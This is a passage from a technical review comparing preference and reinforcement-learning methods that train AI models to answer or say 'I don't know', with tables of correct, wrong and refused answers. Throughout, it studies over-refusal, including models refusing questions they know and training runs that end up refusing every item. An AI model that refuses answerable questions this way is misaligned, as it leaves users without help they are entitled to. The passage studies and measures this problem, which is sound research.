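In the second test, the prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and gave one example of a correct answer and one of a refusal.

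| Training | 7B: correct | 7B: justified refusals | 7B: Truthful rate | 13B: correct | 13B: justified refusals | 13B: Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 12.4 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 19.8 | 69.4 |
| SFT | 27.6 | 36.8 | 64.4 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 67.3 |
| DPO | 45.3 | 17.8 | 63.1 | 49.7 | 21.4 | 71.1 |
| CPO | 42.8 | 24.5 | 67.3 | 43.7 | 30.3 | 74.0 |
| ORPO | 40.0 | 26.5 | 66.5 | 42.7 | 33.9 | 76.6 |

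In one published example, the 7B model couldn't answer the question reliably. The untrained model and the DPO model both wrongly named the engineer Thomas Telford, while the CPO and ORPO models refused to answer. In another example, the SFT model refused a question that the untrained model had correctly answered with "Norway".

### Do preference methods strike a better balance?

When the prompt contains no examples, SFT has the highest Truthful rate, Song and colleagues' main measure, for both model sizes. This contradicts their conclusion that DPO, CPO and ORPO offer a better trade-off than SFT. With examples, CPO and ORPO beat SFT by 2 to 3 points for the 7B model and 7 to 9 for the 13B model. The headline improvement, from 57.9% to 67.3%, compares the untrained 7B model with the CPO model when both have examples, but SFT reached 67.1% without them.

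DPO comes closest to undoing the refusal training. Without examples in the prompt, justified refusals fell from 32.7% after SFT to 5.5% after DPO in the 7B model, and from 39.1% to 6.7% in the 13B model. The 7B model also gave more correct answers than before any training, but not when the prompt contained examples. DPO may therefore have changed the wording of the model's answers more than its knowledge.

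SFT's high Truthful rate has a drawback too. After SFT, the 7B model's share of correct answers was 11.4 points lower than the untrained model's, and 17.9 points lower when both had examples. The SFT-trained 13B model with examples refused nearly every unknown question, but its Truthful rate was lower than the untrained model's.

The published totals don't show how much of this loss is over-refusal. After SFT, 32.9% of the 7B model's replies without examples in the prompt were neither correct answers nor justified refusals. These replies could be refusals of known questions or wrong answers. The trust score distinguishes between the two, but the Truthful rate doesn't. SFT's trust score, out of a possible 100, would be 34.4 if all these replies were refusals and 1.5 if all were wrong answers. The second case is implausible because the model would have to refuse 82% of unknown questions and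 no known ones.

The possible range is narrower for DPO. If the model refused known questions no more often than unknown ones, its trust score was between 9.3 and about 17.5. SFT would score higher than that if at least half of its 32.9% were refusals. We therefore can't tell from these figures which method is better, even when the penalty for a wrong answer is only as large as the reward for a correct one.

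### Why DPO might remove refusals

The mix of pairs is a possible explanation, though Song and colleagues didn't test it. The template is rejected more often than chosen, so the model can lower the average loss by making the template less likely for every question, without recognizing which questions it can answer.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Let $d$ be the change in the logarithm of the template's probability divided by that of the competing answer, and suppose it is the same for every question. The average loss is then

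$$
\mathcal{L}(d) = -0.6\,\log\sigma(-\beta d) - 0.4\,\log\sigma(\beta d)
$$

which is lowest when $d = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.4}{0.6}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is about −4.1, so the template becomes 58 times less likely relative to the answer. If the SFT model refused with a probability of 80%, it would now refuse with a probability of about 6.5%. Yet the average loss would fall only from 0.693 to 0.673.

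The table applies the same formula to other mixes, assuming that the model can't distinguish known questions from unknown ones and that training continues until the loss stops falling.

| Pairs with the refusal chosen | Change in the refusal's odds | Refusal probability, starting from 80% | Refusal probability, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Divided by 58 | 6.5% | Almost 0% |
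| 50% | None | 80% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | Multiplied by 58 | 99.6% | 0.006% |
| 70% | Multiplied by about 4,800 | Almost 100% | 0.5% |

A model that distinguished the two groups of questions could lower the loss much further, so real training should combine a general shift with some learning about individual questions. The size of the general shift also depends on $\beta$, which Song and colleagues don't give. With $\beta = 0.5$, the 40% mix would reduce a refusal probability of 80% only to 64%.

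The results for CPO and ORPO fit this explanation because both kept more than twice as many justified refusals as DPO, although they also differ from it in other ways. Their SFT term penalizes the model if the refusal template becomes improbable on unknown questions. If the model had to give the template the same probability on every question, SFT alone would settle at 40%, the template's share of the targets, rather than near zero.

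Son and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal overlap inside text-only models, which offers indirect support. If refusals of known and unknown questions overlap in the same way, training against one kind would also reduce the other.

#### Evidence from other experiments

The text-only experiment by Cheng and colleagues used the same two kinds of pair, but DPO preserved most of the refusals. On TriviaQA, correct answers rose from 28.6% after SFT to 39.3% after DPO, while justified refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. The Truthful rate rose from 74.8% to 77.9%.

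About 55% of the test questions were unknown. If the preference pairs had a similar mix, a general shift would have increased refusals, not reduced them. But the pairs came from the SFT model's own replies, and that model already refused most unknown questions. It may have given too few wrong answers to make a pair for every unknown question, which would leave more pairs in which the refusal was the rejected response.

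The source of the pairs could also explain why this model kept more refusals than LLaVA-1.5 did. In Visual-Idk, the rejected wrong answers came from the original model, and SFT had already made many of them less likely. DPO could increase the margin for those pairs by making the wrong answers even less likely, without making refusals more common. Cheng and colleagues' pairs instead penalized mistakes that the SFT model still made. They also trained for one pass instead of three, at half the learning rate, and added a small SFT term.

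The SFT term made a large difference at the usual threshold of 10 in 10, where DPO had a Truthful rate of 66.1% without it and 77.9% with it at a weight of 0.01. At a threshold of 5 in 10, the rate was slightly higher without the term, at 74.3% compared with 72.4%. This complicates the explanation based on the mix, because the stricter threshold labels more questions unknown and so should favor the refusal template. However, the grader looked for the template's exact wording, so it may have missed some garbled refusals.

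The same pairs can also be used without changing the SFT model. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on them, had the SFT model produce ten replies to each question, and kept the one with the highest reward. This gave 38.4% correct answers and 40.6% justified refusals, for a total Truthful rate of 79.0%, the highest in the experiment. The pairs thus contained enough information to reduce over-refusal without losing many useful refusals, though generating ten replies per question takes a lot of compute.

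With images, Wang and colleagues also preserved most refusals. They used similar pairs and the same model as Song and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table compares refusal SFT with preference training.

| Test | Untrained: correct | SFT: correct | SFT: refused | Preference training: correct | Preference training: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | 46.1% | 38.6% | 38.8% | 49.1% | 30.3% |
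| A-OKVQA (everyday knowledge) | 78.6% | 55.5% | 36.2% | 72.2% | 17.6% |
| GQA (visual reasoning) | 59.7% | 50.5% | 23.9% | 60.4% | 13.0% |
| MMBench (general abilities) | 62.8% | 46.4% | 39.1% | 58.4% | 18.1% |
| MMMU (college exams) | 34.7% | 15.2% | 69.7% | 19.7% | 56.7% |

Preference training produced more correct answers than SFT on every test, but the model still refused many questions. On BeyondVisQA, where every question is unanswerable, refusals fell only from 75.3% to 67.8%. The difference from Visual-Idk may come from the training data, which includes unanswerable questions, and these are easier to recognize than gaps in knowledge. The data also includes extra pairs for questions the model sometimes gets right, and none of these pairs uses a refusal as the rejected answer.

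The MMMU result shows that over-refusal can persist on unfamiliar material. The preference-trained model's rate of correct answers fell by 15 points on that benchmark, even though its training data penalized needless refusals.

### Changing the mix of pairs

In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of preference pairs for text-only models that answer from retrieved passages. They sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer and whether the passages contained it. If either was true, they labelled the correct answer as preferred to a refusal, and in some pairs to a wrong answer. If neither was true, they labelled the refusal as preferred.

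The model became better at abstaining as the share of questions with no answer in either source rose from 10% to 70%. The score for abstaining combines how many of these questions the model refused with how many of its refusals were justified. Above 70%, the model refused too often and the score fell. As this share grew, the model correctly answered a smaller share of the answerable questions, but the answers it gave were more often correct.

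The best share was well above half, probably because this model had never refused before the training. A model that already refuses too often after SFT should need a smaller share, so no single mix is likely to suit every model.

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the training one at a time. The table shows the results for the version based on Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Answerable questions answered correctly | Questions with no answer in either source that the model refused | Refusals that were justified |
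|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.7% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| No DPO loss | 38.8% | 78.6% | 43.1% |
| No SFT term | 54.6% | 3.5% | 76.6% |
| No questions answerable from both sources | 54.6% | 61.5% | 53.9% |
| No questions answerable only from the model's knowledge | 53.4% | 77.7% | 55.7% |
| No questions answerable only from the passages | 58.5% | 58.7% | 56.5% |
| No questions with no answer in either source | 73.3% | 0% | – |

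The model refused too much when trained without the DPO loss, as LLaVA-1.5 did after SFT. It hardly learned to refuse when the SFT term was removed, which fits the earlier calculation that an extremely rare reply stays rare even after its odds rise several thousandfold.

Questions answerable from both sources appear only in pairs that prefer the correct answer to a refusal, so removing them is the closest test of this pairing. Removing them reduced both correct answers and the share of refusals that were justified. It also changed the overall mix, so the result doesn't separate the value of these examples from the effect of their number.

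When neither source contains the answer, some pairs in this dataset reverse the usual ranking and place a refusal above the correct answer, because Sun and colleagues want to discourage unsupported guesses. For the designer question, such a pair would penalize the model for naming the right person by luck.

Cheng and colleagues changed the mix in two other ways, both with SFT. Raising the threshold for "known" put more refusals into the data, and the trained model refused more. Using labels from other models had a stronger effect. With Llama-2-7b-chat's own labels, the trained model needlessly refused 19.2% of all test questions. This rose to 27.7% with labels from a Mistral model and 36.4% with labels from a Baichuan model, both of which labeled many questions unknown. These labels were also wrong more often about what Llama knew, so the mix can't account for the whole increase.

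### Choosing examples to limit over-refusal

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by choosing better training questions. The evidence for this comes from SFT on text-only models, so it applies to preference pairs only by analogy.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues call their rehearsal-based filtering of the refusal data CRaFT. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how each refusal example would affect the model. It computes the example's gradient, the direction training on it would move the model's weights. An example counts more in training if its gradient is more similar to the average gradient for refusing unknown questions than to the average for refusing known ones.

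The table compares these methods with plain SFT on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Plain SFT labels questions only by whether the model answers them correctly. Each training set contained four unknown questions for every known one.

| Training | Llama-2-7B: correct | Llama-2-7B: wrong | Llama-3-8B: correct | Llama-3-8B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 52.8% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Plain refusal SFT | 44.5% | 39.6% | 63.9% | 21.6% |
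| CRaFT | 43.9% | 36.4% | 53.3% | 9.6% |
| GRAIT | 43.5% | 27.1% | 50.4% | 6.9% |

For Llama-2-7B, GRAIT is clearly more selective than plain SFT, with 12.5 points fewer wrong answers and only 1 point fewer correct ones. For Llama-3-8B, GRAIT and CRaFT mostly made the model more cautious. CRaFT produced 10.6 points fewer correct answers than plain SFT, although it was designed to reduce over-refusal.

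The large improvements both groups report for Llama-3-8B are due to their measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which is accuracy minus a weighted error rate. The weight is the original model's ratio of correct to wrong answers, about 2 for Llama-3-8B on MMLU. There, the score rises from 20.4 with plain SFT to 34.0 with CRaFT and 36.4 with GRAIT. With a weight of 1, as in the trust score, the three are almost equal, at 42.3, 43.7 and 43.5.

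GRAIT's weighting by itself raised the share of correct answers by only 0.3 to 1.7 points across two models and four test sets. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.89 between an example's effects on refusing unknown and known questions. The examples that most increase useful refusals therefore tend to increase needless ones too, and they conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated.

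The choice of known questions made a much larger difference. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the known questions with the highest accuracy, those with the lowest, or a random selection, and kept the ratio of known to unknown questions the same.

| Known questions in the training data | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| Random selection | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
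| Lowest accuracy | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

Refusals varied fourfold even though 80% of the training examples were refusals in every case. Training on questions the model only just knows seems to preserve its correct answers best, probably because these questions most resemble the ones it should refuse. However, the model also gives more wrong answers. This suggests that preference data meant to reduce needless refusals should include known questions near the threshold, not just easy ones like the tower question.

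## Weighting the pairs when the model is right only some of the time

Suppose we ask the model in the bridge example which river the bridge crosses, and six of its ten replies are correct. Any fixed label for this question is partly arbitrary. Under the thresholds used by Cheng and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, the model should refuse the question, while Xu and colleagues would prefer the right river to a wrong one and leave refusals out. Wang and colleagues use two pairs and weight them by sampled accuracy.

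### Confidence-aware DPO

Wang and colleagues call their method confidence-aware DPO (CA-DPO). It weights the two pairs for each mixed question, correct over wrong and refusal over wrong. If $A$ is the sampled accuracy and $h$ is again the log-ratio between the trained and reference models, the loss for the question is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = -A\,\log\sigma\big(\beta h(y_{\text{correct}}) - \beta h(y_{\text{wrong}})\big) - (1-A)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta h(y_{\text{refusal}}) - \beta h(y_{\text{wrong}})\big)
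$$

The first update pushes the wrong answer down equally hard for every mixed question. The correct answer gets a share of the upward push equal to the model's accuracy on that question, and the refusal gets the rest. At an accuracy of 0.7, for example, the correct answer gets 70% and the refusal 30%. Plain DPO on the same two pairs would divide the upward push evenly.

The table shows the loss at three possible later stages, with $\beta = 0.1$.

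| Log-ratio of correct answer | Log-ratio of refusal | Log-ratio of wrong answer | Loss at accuracy 0.7 | Loss at accuracy 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| +1 | +3 | −2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In the first two rows, the loss is slightly lower when the reply with the larger weight has gained more. The last row shows a gap in the method, because neither pair compares the correct answer with the refusal. The model can therefore bring the loss close to zero just by making the wrong answer rare. If it mostly refused the river question after SFT, it could keep refusing. Only the known questions have pairs that prefer a correct answer to a refusal, so the model has to apply that preference to the questions it gets right only some of the time.

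The weights also affect the loss only for mixed questions. For known and unknown questions, both terms contain the same pair and the weights add up to 1, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss. Wang and colleagues used about 24,000 pairs, with unknown, mixed and known samples in a ratio of roughly 1:1:2, so the weighting changes the loss on about a quarter of the pairs.

Even there, the weights range only from 0.3 to 0.7 with ten replies per question, and some of that variation is noise. If the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 23% chance that exactly three or seven of its ten replies will be correct, which would give the question one of the two most extreme weights.

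### How much the weighting adds

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training LLaVA-1.5 with four treatments of the mixed questions. The in-domain test has 1,000 questions like those in training, chosen so that the original 7B model would get about half right. The out-of-domain results are averages over A-OKVQA, GQA, MMMU and MMBench. All figures, including the trust score, are out of 100.

| Model and pairs for mixed questions | In-domain: correct | In-domain: refused | In-domain: trust score | Outside: correct | Outside: refused | Outside: trust score |
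|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, refusal over wrong | 47.5 | 30.2 | 25.2 | 50.3 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| 7B, correct over wrong | 51.0 | 26.3 | 28.3 | 55.1 | 18.6 | 28.8 |
| 7B, both, unweighted | 49.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 | 52.9 | 20.4 | 26.1 |
| 7B, both, weighted | 49.1 | 30.3 | 28.5 | 52.7 | 26.4 | 31.7 |
| 13B, refusal over wrong | 47.1 | 36.1 | 30.3 | 52.7 | 24.1 | 29.6 |
| 13B, correct over wrong | 49.6 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 56.4 | 16.5 | 29.2 |
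| 13B, both, unweighted | 48.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 | 55.2 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| 13B, both, weighted | 49.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 55.5 | 21.5 | 32.5 |

The weighted version has the highest trust score in all four comparisons, but some of its leads are too small to mean much. For the 7B model, its in-domain lead over correct-answer pairs alone is 0.2 points. On 1,000 questions, changing one wrong answer to a correct one would produce the same lead.

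Its in-domain lead over the unweighted pairs is 3.2 points. A single trust score from 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, but comparing two models on the same questions is more precise. If the two models' replies differ by one step in value on 20% to 40% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 to 2.0 points. That makes the lead 1.6 to 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

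The outside results are stronger. The weighted 7B model scored 5.6 points higher than the unweighted one, well beyond the sampling error for test sets of this size. Its refusal rate was 6.0 points higher and its rate of correct answers only 0.2 points lower, so nearly all the added refusals replaced wrong answers.

But this comparison probably overstates the benefit of the weighting. Outside the training domain, the unweighted 7B model did worse than the models trained on either pair alone. That is odd for a mixture of the two and could be the result of an unlucky training run. The 13B model has no such dip, and the weighting improves it by only 0.9 points in-domain and 1.3 outside. Plain DPO also counts both pairs in full, whereas CA-DPO's weights add up to 1, so plain DPO gives mixed questions about twice as much influence as CA-DPO does. Wang and colleagues chose the 1:1:2 ratio because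 it gave CA-DPO its best trust scores on in-domain and outside datasets, and a different ratio might suit plain DPO better.

Differences in refusal rates also complicate the comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that a single score can't show which of two models abstains better if one refuses more. They compare models at matched coverage, where both answer the same share of questions. Two of the 7B models can be compared this way, since the weighted model and the one trained with only refusal pairs both refused about 30% of the in-domain questions. The weighted model got 70.4% of its answers right and the other got 68.1%, a small difference that could be noise.

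When two models answer the same share of questions, one can still do better either by choosing more carefully what to refuse or by giving better answers. In text-only models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared a reinforcement-learning method with simply withholding the untrained model's least certain answers. With the best measure of uncertainty, about 84% of the questions each method refused were ones the untrained model would have got wrong. The trained model's remaining advantage came from better answers.

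Something similar may have happened with CA-DPO. The 7B model's in-domain accuracy rose from 46.1% before training to 49.1%, even though it now refused three questions in ten. Ordinary fine-tuning, with correct answers as the targets for all answerable questions, also raised accuracy to 49.1%. Part of the rise in trust score therefore probably comes from practice on similar questions, and would have occurred without training on when to abstain.

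### What the caution costs

On A-OKVQA, CA-DPO reduced the 7B model's correct answers from 78.6% to 72.2% and its wrong answers from 21.4% to 10.1%. The two models score the same when the cost of a wrong answer, $\lambda$, is

$$
\lambda^* = \frac{78.56 - 72.23}{21.44 - 10.13} = \frac{6.33}{11.31} \approx 0.56
$$

The trained model is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.56 times the credit for a correct one. If the penalty is more than about 7.1 times the credit, refusing every question would be better still.

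The next table repeats the calculation for the other outside benchmarks. Its last column gives the break-even penalty if the untrained model had refused questions at random, which would remove equal shares of its correct and wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Break-even cost | Break-even cost with random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 78.6%, 72.2% | 21.4%, 10.1% | 0.56 | 3.7 |
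| MMBench | 62.8%, 58.4% | 37.2%, 23.5% | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| MMMU | 34.7%, 19.7% | 65.3%, 23.7% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| GQA | 59.7%, 60.4% | 40.4%, 26.6% | None | 1.5 |

On GQA, the trained model gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so it is better however heavily wrong answers are penalized. The break-even penalty for a wrong answer is lower on MMMU than on A-OKVQA because the untrained model was wrong on almost two thirds of the MMMU questions, so even random refusals would have removed mostly errors. The trained model did only moderately better than random refusal there. A-OKVQA has the highest break-even penalty of the four benchmarks because the model had the most correct answers to lose, but its refusals were much better targeted at errors there than on MMMU.

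On A-OKVQA, refusal SFT alone gave 16.7 points fewer correct answers than CA-DPO and only 1.9 points fewer wrong ones. SFT would score higher than CA-DPO only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 9 times the credit for a correct one, and with a penalty that large, refusing every question would score higher than either method.

Xu and colleagues instead express the penalty for errors through a reliability score, which gives a weight of $\alpha$ to avoiding errors and $1-\alpha$ to answering correctly. This is equivalent to a penalty of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so the break-even point on A-OKVQA is an $\alpha$ of about 0.36. In their main results, however, they set $\alpha$ to the share of questions the model answers, so the penalty differs between models and a break-even comparison is impossible.

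CA-DPO's weights also assume a fixed penalty for wrong answers. They favor the correct answer over refusal when the sampled accuracy is above 0.5, which is the right threshold only for a penalty of 1. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trains text-only models with an adjustable penalty, suggests a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, so a model should answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. Multiplying CA-DPO's refusal weight by the penalty $\lambda$ would make the two weights equal at the matching threshold, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The mixed band would also have to move, because at a penalty of 100 a question with an accuracy of 0.9 would no longer count as known.

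### Choosing pairs by the source of the answer

Divide-Then-Align, the text-only method from Sun and colleagues (May 2025), chooses pairs by whether the model or the retrieved passages can supply the answer. To test the model's own knowledge, they sample its answers without passages and apply a threshold. GPT-4o judges whether the passages contain or imply the answer. In a check of 100 cases, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, compared with 76% for simple answer matching.

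The two tests divide the questions into four groups, each with its own pairs:

| Model knows the answer | Passages contain the answer | Chosen reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | Refusal; wrong answer given with the passages |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Refusal; wrong answers given with and without the passages |
| No | No | Refusal | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; the correct answer |

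When Sun and colleagues used both tests to choose the pairs, 64.1% of all replies from the version based on Llama-2-7B were either correct answers or justified refusals. This fell to 58.9% when they chose the pairs by the passages alone, and to 45.8% when they used only the model's own knowledge. In the last case, training penalized the model for using answers that it could have read in the passages.

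Including wrong answers among the rejected replies seems to make a model more willing to refuse. Removing them leaves only comparisons between the correct answer and a refusal, the opposite of how CA-DPO treats mixed questions. The model then refused 38.5% of the questions with no answer in either source, down from 65.0%, although a larger share of its refusals were justified (80.6%, up from 61.7%).

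According to the published rates, the model gave 46.2% correct and 53.8% wrong answers before this training. Afterwards, it gave about 42% correct and 22% wrong answers, and refused the rest. The training therefore breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.14 times the credit for a correct one, compared with 0.86 for random refusals. But this scoring gives no credit for a correct answer when neither source contains it, so the refusals lose somewhat more than these figures show.

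Divide-Then-Align reduces the sampled accuracy to a yes or no, so it doesn't solve the problem of mixed questions. Its four groups also wouldn't transfer directly to images. A retrieved passage can replace the model's knowledge, so one source is enough. But to say who designed the bridge in a photograph, a model has to both recognize the bridge and know the designer's name.

### What came after

Later multimodal work also weights preference data, but mostly by something other than the model's accuracy on the question. Qiu and colleagues adjust for how easy a pair is. In HalluVL-DPO, Khayatan and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by an estimate of how informative the pair is, based on the difference in meaning between the two replies. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) directs training towards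 individual tokens that the model fails to ground in the image. These methods are meant to reduce hallucination, not to train the model to choose between answering and refusing.

*From Mirage to Grounding* (2026) addresses the choice between answering and refusing in models that turn circuit diagrams into Verilog, a hardware description language. The first few tokens determine whether the model writes code or refuses. Ordinary ORPO weighted all tokens equally, so this choice had little influence on the loss, and the model increasingly produced the shorter refusals even for valid diagrams. To correct this, the paper gives the first tokens extra weight. CA-DPO could have the same problem when a long explained answer is paired with a short refusal, and weighting whole pairs by accuracy wouldn't correct it.

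Later work uses accuracy as CA-DPO does mainly in reinforcement learning, where the model produces new replies during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies text-only search agents, scales the model's estimated chance of being right by an adjustable factor and sets the basic reward for a refusal to one minus the result. This reward is close to CA-DPO's refusal weight. The method then raises it if the model refuses too little and lowers it if the model refuses too much.

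The closest multimodal successor is *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). As in BAPO, the model produces eight replies to each question during training, so the estimate of its accuracy stays current. A reply of "I am not sure" earns a reward if fewer than 40% of the eight replies are correct, and a penalty if the question counts as answerable. *SAVOR* also trains the model to state its confidence in each answer. *VL-Calibration* (2026) also does this, but with separate confidence figures for what the model sees and how it reasons.

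When Ding and colleagues removed the abstention reward, InternVL3-8B's score on MMHal-Bench fell from 4.85 to 4.35 out of 6, while its score on POPE's yes-or-no questions hardly changed. General ability was also about the same before and after the full training. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the model needlessly refused, so these results can't be used to calculate the penalty per needless refusal at which the abstention reward would break even.

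Their case against preference pairs is weaker than it looks. They report that, on the hardest part of POPE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.175 in the original model to 0.239 with HA-DPO and 0.258 with RLHF-V, and they attribute the increase to overconfidence. But the RLHF-V model's score implies that it answered at least 87% of these questions correctly. Even if it had always claimed to be certain, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by at most 0.13, so either it was often underconfident or the figures contain an error.

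Another approach leaves the decision to refuse out of the model's training. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, trains Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer multiple-choice questions and then freezes it. A small classifier uses the probabilities the model gives to its first token, and replaces the answer with "none of the above" if the question seems unanswerable. Zhang sets the classifier's threshold according to how many correct answers the user is willing to lose on a separate set of questions.

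The test has 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable items. With a limit of 0.5% on lost answers, the system abstained correctly on 74.1% of the unanswerable items, up from 54.6%, and lost 8 correct answers. Refusal SFT from the same starting model reached 87.5%, but lost 140 correct answers and corrected 33 wrong ones. Compared with the system, SFT produced about 680 more correct abstentions and about 100 fewer correct answers. SFT would be the better choice for many uses, but users can change Zhang's threshold without retraining, whereas CA-DPO fixes the balance between answering and refusing during training.

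Neither Ding and colleagues nor Zhang compared their methods with CA-DPO. Their methods use newer models and set the level of caution more flexibly, but their experiments don't show that these methods handle mixed questions better than two weighted pairs would on the same model.

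## Scoring answers with numbers instead of ranking them in pairs

A preference pair records that "I don't know who designed it" is better than a wrong name, but not how much better, and CA-DPO's weights don't provide this either. Reinforcement learning can use the size of the difference because it trains on a number for each reply. The usual scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, with the same $\lambda$ used earlier to evaluate finished models.

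### From the penalty to a threshold

An answer that is right with probability $p$ scores $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, so it beats a refusal, which scores 0, only if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The model has to be right more than 50% of the time when $\lambda = 1$, and more than 90% of the time when $\lambda = 9$.

| Question | Chance of being right | Average score for answering, $\lambda = 1$ | Average score for answering, $\lambda = 9$ |
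|---|---|---|---|
| How many towers does the bridge have? | 100% | +1 | +1 |
| Which river does it cross? | 60% | +0.2 | −3 |
| Who designed it? | 0% | −1 | −9 |

The penalty changes the best reply only for the river question, which the model should answer at $\lambda = 1$ and refuse at $\lambda = 9$.

Adding the same amount to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold, so we can compare papers that use different scales. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal $r$, the equivalent penalty is $\lambda = (1+r)/(1-r)$. A refusal reward of 0.8 is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 9.

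### How training uses the scores

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several replies to the same question, and a grader scores each one. Training then makes replies more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it.

Suppose eight replies to the river question contain three correct answers, two wrong ones and three refusals. At $\lambda = 1$ the average score is 0.125, so the refusals are slightly below average and become less likely. At $\lambda = 9$ the average is −1.875, so the refusals are above average and become more likely. The correct answers get the strongest push upwards in both cases.

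Standard GRPO also divides each reply's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If the replies to the designer question are two refusals and six wrong names, the refusals come out at +1.73 and the wrong names at −0.58, whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 9. If all eight replies are refusals, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the rewards, so a model that has started refusing everything can get stuck doing so.

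### Results on text

Whitehead and colleagues used the scoring rule in 2022 to evaluate VQA models, but the rest of the idea comes from text-only work. In November 2025, *Honesty over Accuracy* introduced Reinforced Hesitation, which adds the penalty to ordinary training on problems with checkable answers. Its first experiment shows that putting the scoring rule in the prompt isn't enough. Eleven large models were given the rule this way, with penalties of up to 100, and typically still refused less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

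The training experiments used logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B with each penalty. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never refused. With penalties of 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model refused 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

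The model trained with a penalty of 20 refused every puzzle. This was a training failure, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 per puzzle when tested with a penalty of 20, while refusing everything scores 0. The penalty-10 model came close to the same failure, refusing 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training before the rate fell to about 10%. This is probably because a model makes many mistakes early in training, so refusing scores best until it learns to solve the puzzles.

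On harder school mathematics, with Qwen3.5-4B, the trade-off was more gradual:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

By these figures, the penalty-10 model is better than the penalty-1 model only if an error is penalized more than about seven times as heavily as a correct answer is rewarded. This is roughly what one would want from the two settings.

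*TruthRL* (2025) fixes the penalty at 1 and applies it to factual questions. Adjusting the rewards seems to be a poor way to control how often models answer these questions. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained models by this method with different refusal rewards, the share of questions the models answered barely changed. The results may differ from those of Reinforced Hesitation because a hard puzzle looks harder than an easy one, whereas an obscure trivia question can look just like a familiar one.

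Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which trains the model only to answer correctly and then withholds the answers that a separate confidence estimator rates lowest. Every method started from the same model and used the same data. When the simpler method answered the same share of questions as the *TruthRL* model, its answers were wrong 1.5 percentage points less often on average. It won 17 of 27 comparisons, a narrow lead. The gap was 8.1 points against R-Tuning, a form of refusal SFT. Users of the simpler method can also change the share of questions it answers without retraining.

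*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) offers weaker support for the same conclusion. The team trained Qwen3-14B with the required confidence $\tau$ stated in the prompt. A correct answer earned $1-\tau$ and a wrong one lost $\tau$, which is equivalent to $\lambda = \tau/(1-\tau)$. They compared four versions of this training with a separately trained selector that decides whether to show the original model's answer.

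On TriviaQA, the selector showed 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A filter based on the original model's adjusted confidence showed 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, but each run used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector. The planned tests also compared the versions of reinforcement learning with each other, not with the selector. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, even the selector scored worse than refusing everything.

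#### When refusing scores below guessing

Abstain-R1 (Liang et al., April 2026) rewards a model for refusing unanswerable questions and gives extra reward for identifying what is missing. On answerable questions, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1.

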